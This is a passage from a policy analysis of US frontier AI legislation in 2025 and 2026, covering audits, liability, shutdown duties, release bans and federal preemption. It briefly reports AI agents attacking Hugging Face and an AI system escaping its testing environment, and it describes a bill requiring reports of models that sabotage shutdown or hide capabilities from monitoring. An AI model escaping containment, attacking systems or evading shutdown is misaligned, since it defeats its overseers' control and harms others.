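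Even less evidence suggests that auditors had become plentiful. In May 2026, the trade groups complained of the same shortage that the staff of California's privacy committee had acknowledged in July 2025. NYU Stern did not claim in reply that the shortage was over, but argued that developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare and that the law itself would encourage people to enter the field. The California staff had made the same argument for a fixed future date.

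Legislators may have become more worried. Wisor testified that three leading companies had found, in their own evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Such concerns would make legislators and governors willing to accept a stricter bill. The July 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, cannot have contributed, because they happened after both floor votes and the signing.

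Low additional cost and greater concern about the models together best explain why the audit requirement was enacted. Neither factor was as strong in California in the summer of 2025, when no state had yet required a frontier AI framework.

### What Illinois proves about California

The Illinois law shows that a legislature can pass an audit requirement for frontier developers, a governor can sign it, and leading developers will not necessarily fight it. It also shows that a shortage of auditors need not rule out such a requirement if it takes effect late enough. Anyone who defends California's deletion of its audit requirement by denying any of this has to explain why California was different.

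SB 53 may be that reason. If companies' existing frameworks and a ready-made text helped Illinois, its audit requirement was easier to enact in 2026 partly because California had accepted a law without one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the changes after SB 53 matter. Someone starts with a 50 percent chance that Newsom would have signed SB 53 with the audit. If he would have, the chance that a state like Illinois would enact an audit within a year is 90 percent. If he would not have, that chance might be 30 percent, assuming little had changed since SB 53. The Illinois law would then raise the estimate that Newsom would have signed to 75 percent. But the chance might instead be 60 percent, because companies were already following California's law and legislators were more worried. The estimate would then rise only to 60 percent. An audit law enacted before SB 53 would have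 been much better evidence.

Illinois legislators also had leverage that California's no longer have. Pritzker had to choose between the audit bill and no state law, but a California governor could veto the same bill and still have SB 53.

### Laws that create an auditing profession

Some states have begun to directly address the lack of qualified auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws and one Virginia law, all enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the California bills and advised on the Illinois bill.

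California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (outside bodies that check AI developers). Its companion, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 goes less far. It directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

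As the coalition describes them, none of these laws requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. California has therefore arranged to register auditors after dropping the requirement that frontier developers hire them. Its committee staff had proposed in 2025 that the state require audits first and register auditors later, and Illinois has taken that course.

The two approaches may support each other. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the coalition considers a voluntary 2023 framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology the only generally recognized guide to managing AI risk. California's working groups could supply something more specific. An auditor who visits a developer's California offices to do the Illinois audit might also need to join California's register.

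These laws make one objection to future audit bills less persuasive. But they are weak evidence of what Newsom would have accepted in 2025, because it is much easier for a governor to agree to regulate auditors than to require audits of the state's largest technology companies.

### Utah's disclosure bill

Utah seemed likely to pass a transparency law. In 2024 it had become the first state to enact a law specifically on generative AI, which required companies to disclose when people were interacting with the technology. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, proposed HB 286 to extend this approach to frontier developers.

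The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and applied its main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish safety plans, child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers would have had 15 days to report safety incidents, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The child protection plans and the right to sue went somewhat beyond SB 53, but accounts of the bill mention no audit, shutdown duty or release ban.

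On 27 January 2026, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" it on 5 February, which in Utah means setting a bill aside on the floor calendar. The House never voted on it and struck its enacting clause on 6 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026).

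Broadband Breakfast writes that the bill died in the state senate, but this record shows it never left the House. The mistake is understandable, because the White House addressed its letter against the bill to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) has a single operative sentence, in which the office declares itself "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls it "unfixable" without giving a legal argument or naming a provision.

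The letter's effect is less certain than the headlines suggest. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside days after the letter. But the letter is dated 12 February, when the bill had already been on hold for a week, so it cannot explain the initial delay.

Private pressure might explain why the bill stalled in the Utah House. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times in the preceding weeks, urging him to drop the bill and telling him no change would help. The House may also have paused the bill for an ordinary reason and then found it too awkward to bring back.

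In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group, said the letter had created enough confusion to doom the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz is a more useful source because he led the chamber that let the bill die. He said that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill, which is consistent with McKay's account but does not confirm it.

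The White House cannot veto a state bill. The leaders of the Utah House, who control what comes to a vote, blocked the Utah bill, and they apparently gave great weight to the views of a president from their own party. Similarly, Florida's senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and told reporters he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

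Hochul sent the New York sponsors the text she was willing to sign, and they could bargain over it. Fiefia could not bargain with his opponents, because they said no change to the bill would help. Leaving out the binding provisions may have been necessary to enact a frontier AI law in Utah, but it was not sufficient.

Utah's leaders were open to some AI regulation. News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* reported that a bill on companion chatbots was moving quickly while HB 286, with its publication duty for frontier developers, was stuck. Whether a legislature will accept a duty therefore depends on its subject as well as its strictness.

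Party does not determine the limit either. In May, a large majority of Illinois Republicans voted for audits, three months after Utah Republicans had set aside a disclosure bill. But Democrats controlled the Illinois legislature and could have passed the bill without Republican votes, while in Utah Republicans made the decision.

The strongest requirement that could be enacted for frontier developers was therefore weaker than a modest disclosure bill in Utah in early 2026, and at least as strong as a yearly compliance audit in Illinois that May. A claim that nothing stronger could have passed has to specify the state and the year. Utah's limit may also change. On 23 June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Many things affect primary results, but Republican voters evidently did not punish him for the bill, and as a senator-elect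 he will have another chance to introduce one in 2027.

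## Liability, shutdown duties and bans on unsafe release

Illinois enacted the kind of audit that California had dropped, but no state has enacted any of the other three binding provisions. SB 1047 contained all three, and the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 contained a release ban. It is harder to judge whether these provisions had to be dropped, because sponsors mostly left them out of new bills before anyone could bargain over them. The answer therefore depends largely on what the clauses would have required and whether milder wording could have met the objections.

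### What SB 1047 would have added to negligence law

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* summarizes the state's existing rule that people and companies are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Someone hurt by a frontier model can therefore sue its developer without an AI-specific law, but has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. All three are difficult to prove if a stranger misused the model.

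SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let the Attorney General sue for damages over violations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place before release. Other clauses would have made such a case easier to prove. They would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, back to the model.

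The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability onto customers. It would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit liability and this would frustrate recovery.

The bill gave the right to claim damages only to the Attorney General. Victims would have kept their ordinary claims and could have cited a breach of the bill as evidence of negligence. The liability section sent penalties to a state law-enforcement fund but did not specify who would receive any damages. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt. Negligence law mostly applies after an injury, so this power was probably the bill's largest addition to it.

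Transformer wrote that SB 1047 would have held large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models, but the bill would not have imposed strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm however careful it was. Harm alone would not have made a developer liable, because the Attorney General had to prove a violation, and the central safety duties required only reasonable care. The release ban came closest to strict liability. It depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, so a developer that had tested carefully but misjudged the result might still have broken it. But a developer would not have owed damages under the ban for a disaster that grew out of a reasonable risk.

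Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in a letter that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. According to Transformer, the firm and its allies warned that liability would stifle small companies and misleadingly claimed that developers could go to jail for other people's misuse of their models.

Misuse was the more serious worry. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, written on behalf of the trade group NetChoice, Hedger (2025) asked Hochul to reject the RAISE Act, arguing that nobody holds a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds. The best reply is that carmakers do pay when a defective design injures someone, even if a driver's mistake contributed to the crash. SB 1047 likewise covered only harm that the developer had itself caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing a model.

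### What SB 53 leaves to the courts

SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Ordinary negligence law still applies. Transformer suggested that the published safety policies could help victims use it, because judges and juries could consult them when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

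If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help people make biological weapons, then releases one without that test, a victim's lawyer could argue that the company knew of the danger, named a precaution and skipped it. If the framework contained no such promise, the lawyer could point to competitors whose frameworks did. SB 1047 would have written a similar comparison between developers into law, whereas SB 53 leaves courts to decide how much weight to give it.

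The same documents can help the defense. A developer that kept its promises, and promised about as much as its competitors, can present that as proof of reasonable care. Courts can still find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. But if developers all promise little in their frameworks, a jury would have to find the higher standard somewhere else.

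A framework also does little to prove that a particular model caused a particular injury, and SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to make harm traceable. Dropping liability therefore left victims with less evidence and without the Attorney General as a powerful ally.

Attempts to increase liability have continued. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase it. She also describes an Illinois bill, SB 3261, that would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic supported that bill. Transformer traces SB 315 to SB 3261, but the act Pritzker signed bars private suits under its provisions.

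### An Illinois bill that offered immunity

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have reduced liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February. It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harm unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model.

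Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. The protection therefore covered only the largest disasters. If a developer's carelessness led to 99 deaths and little property damage, the families could still have sued for negligence, but they could not have sued over 100 deaths.

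Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are unusual tests for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, where fault typically does not matter. She also thought intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI.

The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol could be a high-level summary, and a developer that published nothing would have lost the protection but faced no penalty. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept nearly the same two substitutes in August 2025. The resemblance helps explain why OpenAI liked the bill, though it does not show that the company drafted it.

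Another clause treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's substantially similar safety framework. A company that already obeyed SB 53 could have argued that this alone protected it in Illinois.

*It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprinted an April WIRED report that OpenAI, which had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable, was backing SB 3444. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

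By mid-May, OpenAI had changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability protection, as Miller reported in a later column. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it favored a coordinated approach to safety, and that it had been silent on liability. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's structure, because the publication requirements were only conditions for receiving the protection. Without the protection, the bill would have required almost nothing.

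SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after passing SB 315.

The table compares what each bill would have meant for a claim over a disaster large enough to count as critical harm.

| | Ordinary negligence law | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | SB 3444 (not passed) |
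|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can claim damages | Injured people | Injured people under ordinary law; the Attorney General under the bill | Injured people under ordinary law | Injured people |
| What they must prove about the developer's conduct | Lack of ordinary care | Lack of ordinary care, or for the Attorney General a violation of the bill | Lack of ordinary care | Intent or recklessness, if the developer met the bill's conditions |
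| Role of the published safety plan | Possible evidence | Required; its quality bears on reasonable care | Required; possible evidence | Optional; a condition of protection |

SB 3444 plainly offered disclosure as a substitute for liability, but it was only one bill, and it failed after its best-known supporter disowned the central clause. The laws that passed preserve existing claims, so disclosure has not replaced liability in any of the three states. The risk is that companies will offer legislators the same exchange again, since many companies now have to publish the documents anyway.

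### The shutdown duty and open weights

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. This meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies and many modified versions.

The bill did not specify when a developer had to use this ability. The developer would have described the conditions in its own safety protocol, which it would then have had to follow. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a real danger if power companies or hospitals come to depend on a model. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model.

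The best-known objection to a shutdown duty concerns models whose developers publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable equipment run and change them. A developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a duty to be able to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

SB 1047's wording answers this objection, because the shutdown duty covered only what the developer controlled. Developers of open models had better reason to worry about the release ban and the duty to put safeguards in place, which had no such limit. Someone who publishes weights cannot withdraw them after discovering a mistake, and users can train away the safeguards, so a court would have had more reason to find the risk unreasonable. The original developer remained responsible for modified versions unless someone else had done enough further training to create a new covered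 model, which took at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Leaving out a shutdown duty evidently did not satisfy defenders of open models, who made the same complaint about New York's RAISE Act. The National Law Review had noted that the bill required no "kill switch" and avoided the more controversial parts of SB 1047. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which also lobbied in California and Illinois, argued in its *Comments on New York AB 6453 RAISE Act* (2025) that open-source developers have limited ability to foresee or control what users do because they do not deal with them directly. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act campaign* objected on similar grounds.

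The shutdown provision that a California committee added to SB 53 in July 2025 was much weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "a disclosure requirement only", meaning that a developer had to say whether it could shut down a model but did not need the ability. The enacted law dropped even this requirement. It requires developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but they can choose whether to mention a shutdown capability.

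The dropped disclosure would have been useful because a company that answered no would have faced awkward questions from customers and legislators, while one that answered yes would have risked a penalty if its answer was materially false.

The shutdown duty came back in Congress a year later. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, companies would have to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the model down completely. The bill would cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

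Unlike SB 1047, this bill would let an official order a company to use the switch. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a slowdown, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department's secretary would first consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day.

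The bill would also require companies to report incidents within 15 days, including some much smaller than the disasters in the state laws. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* mentions unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. A company would also have to report a model that sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction or hid a capability from monitoring, even if nobody was hurt.

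### The ban on unsafe release

One sentence in the version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk ...". Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to train or evaluate models or to comply with the law. The ban could have stopped a company from using a dangerous model to write software, even if it never offered the model to customers. SB 1047's ban also covered internal use.

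The developer would have judged the risk itself, without an official approving the model in advance. If the developer appeared to have misjudged it, the Attorney General could have sued for a penalty or an injunction.

Neither bill defined an unreasonable risk, but negligence law offers one way to assess it. Under the test Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*). Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of expected damage, so releasing the model without it would be unreasonable. If the safeguard lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it prevents $100,000 of expected damage, and the developer could reasonably omit it.

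Hedger called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with nearly unlimited uses, and Hochul also complained of vagueness when she signed it. The AI Alliance wrongly called the standard "subjective". Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have done, not what this developer or the Attorney General believed. The complaint about ambiguity is stronger, because nobody can reliably tell whether a new model raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point or by a hundredth of one, and in the example, whether the release is legal depends on the answer.

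Existing product-safety law provides the best reply. The federal Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and federal auto safety law also relies on the idea of unreasonable risk. Manufacturers have operated under these rules for decades, though they could not predict every misuse of a ladder or a car.

New York's bill also resembled product liability law in how it treated misuse by other people. Besides the tests of cause and foreseeability that the 2026 amendment removed, the bill required that the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or other safety protocols. Similarly, courts in product defect cases often ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available.

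The analogy is limited because regulators have written detailed standards for many products, and courts can draw on past accidents and earlier decisions, while frontier AI has very little of either. SB 1047 partly filled the gap by directing developers to consider industry practice and federal guidance, and by listing factors for courts to weigh. The RAISE Act listed no such factors, and it mentioned industry best practices only as something for developers to consider in their annual reviews of their safety protocols. But New York's final deal created an office with the power to make rules, and legislators could have asked that office to define which risks are unreasonable. Hochul could have requested such a definition instead of the ban's removal if vagueness was her real objection.

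Deleting the ban was also unlikely to win over NetChoice. NetChoice's Hedger objected that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, and that making companies describe how they reduce risks raised free-speech concerns. Both objections also apply to a transparency law.

### Federal proposals to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as co-author. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

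- The Secretary may issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It expires after 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow that.
- A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
- The company can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge it in federal court in Washington.
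- Violating an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation is a crime.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, so the Secretary could use one to make a company fix a fault as well as to keep a model off the market.

This power is narrower than the RAISE Act's ban. The ban would have applied to every deployment, while a federal order would apply only after an official acted, and only to a present or impending danger. A model that might help terrorists in a few years could pose an unreasonable risk without posing an imminent one.

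The federal bill also revives something very close to the unreasonable-risk test. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether their safety measures are strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This test is no more precise than asking whether a risk is unreasonable, and the bill containing it has a Republican sponsor.

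Other federal plans would leave the final release decision with the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which a federal body, CAISI, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute saw liability for severe harms, without blanket protection for companies, as the backstop. A legislature that gives up a release ban therefore has more reason to keep liability, but the states gave up both provisions.

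*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act in November and might advance it without Obernolte. It also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, had called for liability rules and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, so businesses do not uniformly oppose either idea.

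### Which provisions had to go

The evidence that a provision had to be dropped is strongest for the release ban. The sponsors could not get Hochul to restore it, and Newsom had vetoed such a ban as part of SB 1047. It was also the provision most likely to keep a company's product off the market entirely. Some doubt remains because no public account shows that the sponsors offered Hochul a version with a clearer definition, which would have been harder for her to refuse.

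Liability was a main target of the campaign against SB 1047, although Newsom did not complain about damages in the quoted parts of his veto message. Neither he nor Hochul later received a bill that would have let the state claim damages. Legislators could also have kept the less contentious parts, such as the duty to make harm traceable, which nobody with the power to block a bill is known to have rejected. Leaving out damages was probably prudent, but nobody tested whether it was necessary.

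The case that the shutdown duty had to be dropped is weaker still. The duty covered only models that a developer controlled, so it did not require anyone to recall published weights. No public record shows a governor or a committee chair objecting to it. Wiener may have dropped it only because he was abandoning the whole design of SB 1047.

The case that removal was necessary is weakest for the shutdown disclosure that California dropped in 2025. Nobody has said publicly who objected to it. Developers could have complied by adding a sentence or two to a document they already had to publish, and it is hard to believe that Newsom would have vetoed the bill over that.

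## Whether a weak first law helps or hinders stronger ones

Legislators who drop a provision to get a bill signed may hope to restore it later. Critics think a weak first law makes that harder because other governments copy it, Congress may turn it into a national maximum, the public stops worrying, and opponents of regulation find it tolerable. Supporters think a weak first law makes stronger ones easier to pass because it produces evidence, gives the state trained staff, makes companies want their rivals bound by the same rules, and provides a text that later bills can amend.

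Several of these effects can operate at once, but each would lead to a different pattern in who passes stronger laws, where and with whose support. As of December 2026, there is little evidence to check for these patterns, because Newsom signed SB 53 only 14 months earlier.

### Copying

A weak first law can hinder stronger ones if other governments copy it in place of stricter proposals, as New York did when Hochul used California's SB 53 to replace most of the RAISE Act. But other legislators copied California's text and added to it, including an annual audit in Illinois and child protection plans in Fiefia's Utah bill. Congress's first large bill on frontier AI also borrowed heavily from the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and it too contained outside checks.

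New York is therefore the critics' only clear example. It is a good one, because Hochul could not have asked for a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states if California had not already set one. Without California's text, she might have signed more of the original bill, but she might also have vetoed all of it.

Copying can spread strict provisions too. In July 2026, 17 days after Pritzker signed the Illinois act, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with an audit clause that follows the Illinois one almost point by point. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the auditor to report on the same matters as in Illinois and give the developer the same 30 days to publish a redacted version.

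The federal bill would also count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. California and New York had cut that provision from their laws. A federal official would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, while the state laws leave those requirements largely to the developers.

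### A law that opponents can live with

The bargaining model predicts that a governor whose state already has a mild law will refuse some stricter bills that she would have signed if the state had no law. It therefore also predicts that stronger laws will come mainly from governments that have no frontier AI law of their own.

Events so far fit this prediction. Illinois had no such law and enacted an audit requirement. Congress had not passed one either, and its members proposed audits and a power to suspend dangerous models. California and New York already had laws, and neither has restored a binding provision that it dropped. In New York, Gounardes's bill to bring back outside checks is still a proposal. California has arranged to register AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them.

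This evidence is suggestive but weak. It covers four governments over about a year, and legislators rarely rewrite a law before it takes effect, which New York's has not yet done. If California quickly restored the audit requirement, that would not refute the critics either, because the state gets a new governor in January 2027 and, under the model, a stricter law can pass once someone with different views takes office.

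### Public concern

Voters and legislators might also lose interest once a law exists, though there is little sign of this nationally. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But a national survey can't show whether Californians in particular had become complacent, and most respondents lived in states with no frontier AI law.

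Members of Congress have also continued to propose strict bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills that would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Both bills are in committee.

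Alarming events may have kept concern high despite the new laws. In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office when the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such events make it harder to tell whether the laws led to complacency in 2026.

### Companies that already comply

Supporters' best evidence is the behavior of the largest developers. A company that already has to write a framework for California gains if its competitors must do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills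 Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The rest of the industry has been less accommodating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The association's chief economist had estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The economist's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, is better evidence of why companies worry about differing rules.

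That worry complicates the supporters' argument. A company may accept an audit because it wants its rivals audited, or because it hopes to get in exchange a federal law that stops states from adding other requirements. Although such a trade would produce a stronger law, it might prevent further strengthening later.

Most of the other benefits that supporters expect have had little time to appear. If disclosure were producing evidence for stricter rules, sponsors of new bills would cite reports developers filed under SB 53. In 2026 they mostly cited incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face and companies' own test results, which the companies had often published before any law required it. New York's new office could eventually provide evidence on whether specialist staff lead to stronger laws, since it may recommend changes in its annual reports, but the first report is not due until 2028.

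California's law has already been a useful starting point for legislation, but only outside California. No state has yet amended its own frontier AI law to add a binding provision.

### The federal campaign against state laws

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. It can set a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand, or a ceiling, which blocks them. Critics of the concessions have most reason to fear a low ceiling, because it would block stronger laws in every state at once.

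The campaign for a federal moratorium on state AI laws began before SB 53 was enacted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, almost three months before Newsom signed SB 53. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) recounts that Congress failed again that November to pass a moratorium.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that conflicted with national policy and to withhold some federal broadband money from those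 states.

The order also called for a legislative recommendation to Congress. Until a national standard existed, the administration would act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws, according to a passage of the order quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument repeatedly, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. The administration can sue and withhold money, but only Congress or the courts can displace the laws.

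On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that would have stopped states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalizing developers when other people used their models unlawfully. States could still have enforced general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

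Under this approach, a state gained nothing by passing a milder law. SB 53 regulates developers, as SB 1047 would have, and the White House had already called Utah's disclosure bill "unfixable" in February. Dropping binding provisions may have won over governors and companies, but there is no sign that it won over the administration.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

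### An offer of audits in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish frameworks, report incidents and submit to checks by independent verification organizations. LawAI notes that the draft would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the job of running the new system.

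The federal duties on transparency and outside verification would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

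Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. He was right that states could have gone no further on AI development. But for as long as the federal law lasted, developers would have faced stricter duties than California or New York imposes, because the draft required outside checks and neither state does.

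Whether this was a good trade depends on how quickly the states would otherwise have acted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws have a strictness of 0.2 and the federal law would be fixed at 0.4 for three years. If state laws would otherwise have tightened at a steady pace, they would average more than 0.4 over that period only if they more than tripled in strictness, to above 0.6, by the end of the third year. A permanent ceiling is much riskier, because even slow tightening would eventually have passed it.

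Industry groups, including the Business Software Alliance, supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, among others, scrutinized its limits on state law. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to challenge other state measures. Representative Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix reported.

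### The ceiling in the FRONTIER Act

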